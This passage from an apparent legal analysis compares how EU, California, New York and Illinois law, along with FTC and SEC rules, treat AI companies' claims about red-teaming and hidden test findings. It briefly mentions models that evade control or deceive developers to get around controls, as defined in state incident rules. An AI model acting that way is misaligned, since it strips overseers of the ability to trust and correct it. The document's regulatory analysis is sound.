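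SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it writes, though the company decides how much to promise in it. If the framework promises outside red-teaming before every release, skipping the exercise is a violation even if the company never lies about it.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A summary that left out a serious result could be misleading, so this requirement covers some findings that would otherwise stay hidden, but it does not come close to requiring companies to publish every successful attack.

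The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive might have a defence if she relied on a plausible but mistaken report from her testing team, but probably not if she ignored the team's objections.

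Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "catastrophic risk" as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control. This threshold is high, so SB 53 would probably not apply if a company lied about testing its email assistant for biased answers.

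California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to recover it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty covers only large ones. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million and a ban without the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

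The rule on redactions may prove more useful than the penalty. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could then compare it with the public version.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), mostly copies California's law and likewise contains no explicit duty to red-team.

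In California, a framework must describe how a company "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A framework that mentioned outside testing in one vague sentence might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's. New York also lets a new office in its financial regulator require further reporting or publication, so officials could ask for testing dates and model versions without a new law.

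The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier version also prohibited companies from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, according to National Law Review. The current text drops both "knowingly" and "omissions". Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a company knew its statement was false, but a company accused of hiding a finding can more easily argue that it said nothing false.

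A bad test result also doesn't automatically trigger the duty to report safety incidents. New York and Illinois generally define these incidents by actual harm. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not when the deception appears in an evaluation designed to produce it. That exclusion is sensible, because red-teamers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and shouldn't be discouraged from doing so, but it means a red team's most alarming discovery may never be reported to the state as an incident.

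Unlike the other states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company can require it to read documents on site and can restrict its notes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

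The auditors check whether a company complies with the section of the law that covers frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans false statements, so the auditors should be able to compare a red-teaming claim with the company's records. They do not have to attack the model themselves or decide whether the company's plan was good, so a company whose framework promises one day of testing can pass by testing for one day.

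Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement, but a weak process can still pass, as with the White House accord.

Illinois also protects employees who assess safety risks and report violations. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to complain, send them monthly updates and share complaints with its officers and directors every quarter. If managers hide a red-teamer's finding, this may be the most practical way for anyone else to learn of it.

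| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require red-teaming? | Yes | No, only an account of how the company handles risk | No, but the account must be detailed | No, only an account of how the company handles risk |
| The company did no testing | Violation | Violation if its framework promised testing | Same as California | Same as California |
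| It tested less than it claimed | Violation if the testing was inadequate or the company misled the Commission | Violation if it made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Same as California | Same as California |
| It hid findings | Violation if it withheld requested information from the Commission | Violation if the required summary is missing or misleading | Same as California | Same as California, with auditors who can see unredacted material |
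| Maximum fine or penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Key dates | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Law in force January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Misleading customers and investors

None of the three state laws replaces the older rules against deception, and the New York and Illinois texts expressly preserve duties under other laws. The deception rules can apply to a false claim about the email assistant, even if nobody could use the assistant to cause a catastrophe.

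The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. Its 1983 policy statement on deception covers claims and omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Under its policy on advertising evidence, a company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, and one that advertises a particular level of testing must have that level of support.

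The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows how a company's failure to test its product can be used as evidence against it. DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

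Securities law protects investors from misleading claims. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating how a company uses AI. One of them, Delphia, had claimed to use AI and its clients' personal data to help choose investments. The SEC found that it had not. Delphia had admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making misleading claims. It paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

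In Delphia's case, the SEC compared the company's statements with what it had built. Under the rules it used, the SEC needed to prove only negligence and did not have to show that any client had lost money. Proving a red-teaming claim false would likewise require comparing a sentence in a system card with the contracts, logs and test results behind it.

AI developers might be harder to pursue. The SEC used rules for investment advisers, while the main rule against securities fraud generally requires proof that a company misled investors deliberately or recklessly. The false statement must also matter to a reasonable investor. A lie about whether anyone tested a company's flagship model might well matter, but a slightly inflated number of tester-hours might not.

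### Enforcement by December 2026

Much of this law is too new for anyone to know how it works in practice. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine AI developers for only four months, New York's law had not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

A request for information from the Commission is an early step and does not mean that the company has done anything wrong. It can still change the company's behaviour, because staff who might have approved an imprecise sentence for a blog post will check an answer to the Commission more carefully if an error could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a model for its own evaluation.

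A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation is not a finding that any company did something wrong or made a false claim about red-teaming.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model with such strong cybersecurity skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

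The complaint concerned safeguards, but the same argument could easily arise over a promise to red-team. An ambiguous framework gives a company a defence that a precise one would not. The Midas Project also could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

### Testing one sentence against the law

Suppose a large developer writes in the biological weapons section of a system card that "our model underwent extensive external red-teaming". Suppose also that the red-teaming consisted of two contractors spending an afternoon sending the model 300 prepared questions, and that the company then kept training the model for two months. Each part of the developer's claim needs different evidence.

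| Words | Evidence that could show them to be false or misleading |
|---|---|
| "our model" | Version records showing that the testers had an earlier model |
| "underwent" | Access logs showing that nobody tested it before release |
| "extensive" | Invoices for a few hours' work, or a message from a manager calling it a quick check |
| "external" | Contracts or payroll records showing that the testers were employees |
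| "red-teaming" | Transcripts showing a fixed list of questions and no attempt to get past a refusal |

"External" is the easiest word to disprove and "extensive" is the hardest, since the company could argue that 300 questions is a lot. It could also defend "red-teaming" by citing the broadest official definitions, some of which do not require an attack. Its weakest point is probably "our model", because readers would assume that the contractors had tested something close to the released version.

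Under the EU AI Act, the Commission would care more about the afternoon of testing than about how the company described it. It could ask for the test records and consider whether 300 stock questions reflected the state of the art. If the company had signed the code of practice, the Commission could also ask whether the contractors were qualified and independent, and whether they had enough access. Separately, the company could be fined for giving misleading information if it repeated its claim in reply to an official request.

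California's attorney general would probably have grounds to investigate, since the sentence concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. The state would have to show that the sentence was materially misleading, and the company could reply that its staff believed it and had reason to. An email from a red-teamer asking the company to remove the sentence would badly damage that defence. If the company's framework had promised outside testing of the final version, the case would be much simpler, because the state could prove the broken promise from the version records alone.

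New York could apply almost the same test to a sentence published after January 1, 2027, and could also examine whether the company's framework described its outside testing in enough detail. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor could ask for the contracts and transcripts before any official suspected a problem.

If the company used the claim to sell the email assistant, the FTC could ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim, and whether customers relied on such claims when choosing a product. Investors or the SEC would usually need evidence of what executives knew, such as a briefing that accurately described the afternoon of testing. They would also have to overcome the argument that "extensive" is praise too vague for any sensible investor to rely on, which American courts call puffery and often excuse.

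### Do legal duties improve testing or encourage vagueness?

New York's legislators concluded that voluntary disclosure had not worked well enough. In the law's opening findings, they accept that major developers already publish safety frameworks, but say that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. A legal duty applies to companies that would otherwise publish nothing. It also gives safety staff a stronger argument than good practice, because they can tell a product manager that the framework requires a test and that the attorney general can fine the company for skipping it.

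Companies' lawyers, however, can reduce the risk by removing details. "Twelve outside experts spent 500 hours attacking the final version" could be wrong about the number of experts, the hours or the version. "Extensive external red-teaming" is much harder to prove false. Companies have a similar incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because that leaves fewer commitments they could violate. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

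This objection is strongest against California's law, which punishes false statements but requires few specific ones. It is weaker against Article 55, because an EU provider has to test its model no matter how little it promises. New York's requirement for detail should also weaken the objection, if officials are willing to reject vague frameworks.

Audits could reduce the incentive further, since an auditor can ask what "extensive" meant. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in AI companies, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. But they warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and to disclose conflicts of interest, but creates no such body.

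A better answer to vagueness would be to require companies to disclose the basic facts about each test, so that lawyers couldn't protect a company by leaving them out. New York's new office appears to have the power to do this through its rules.
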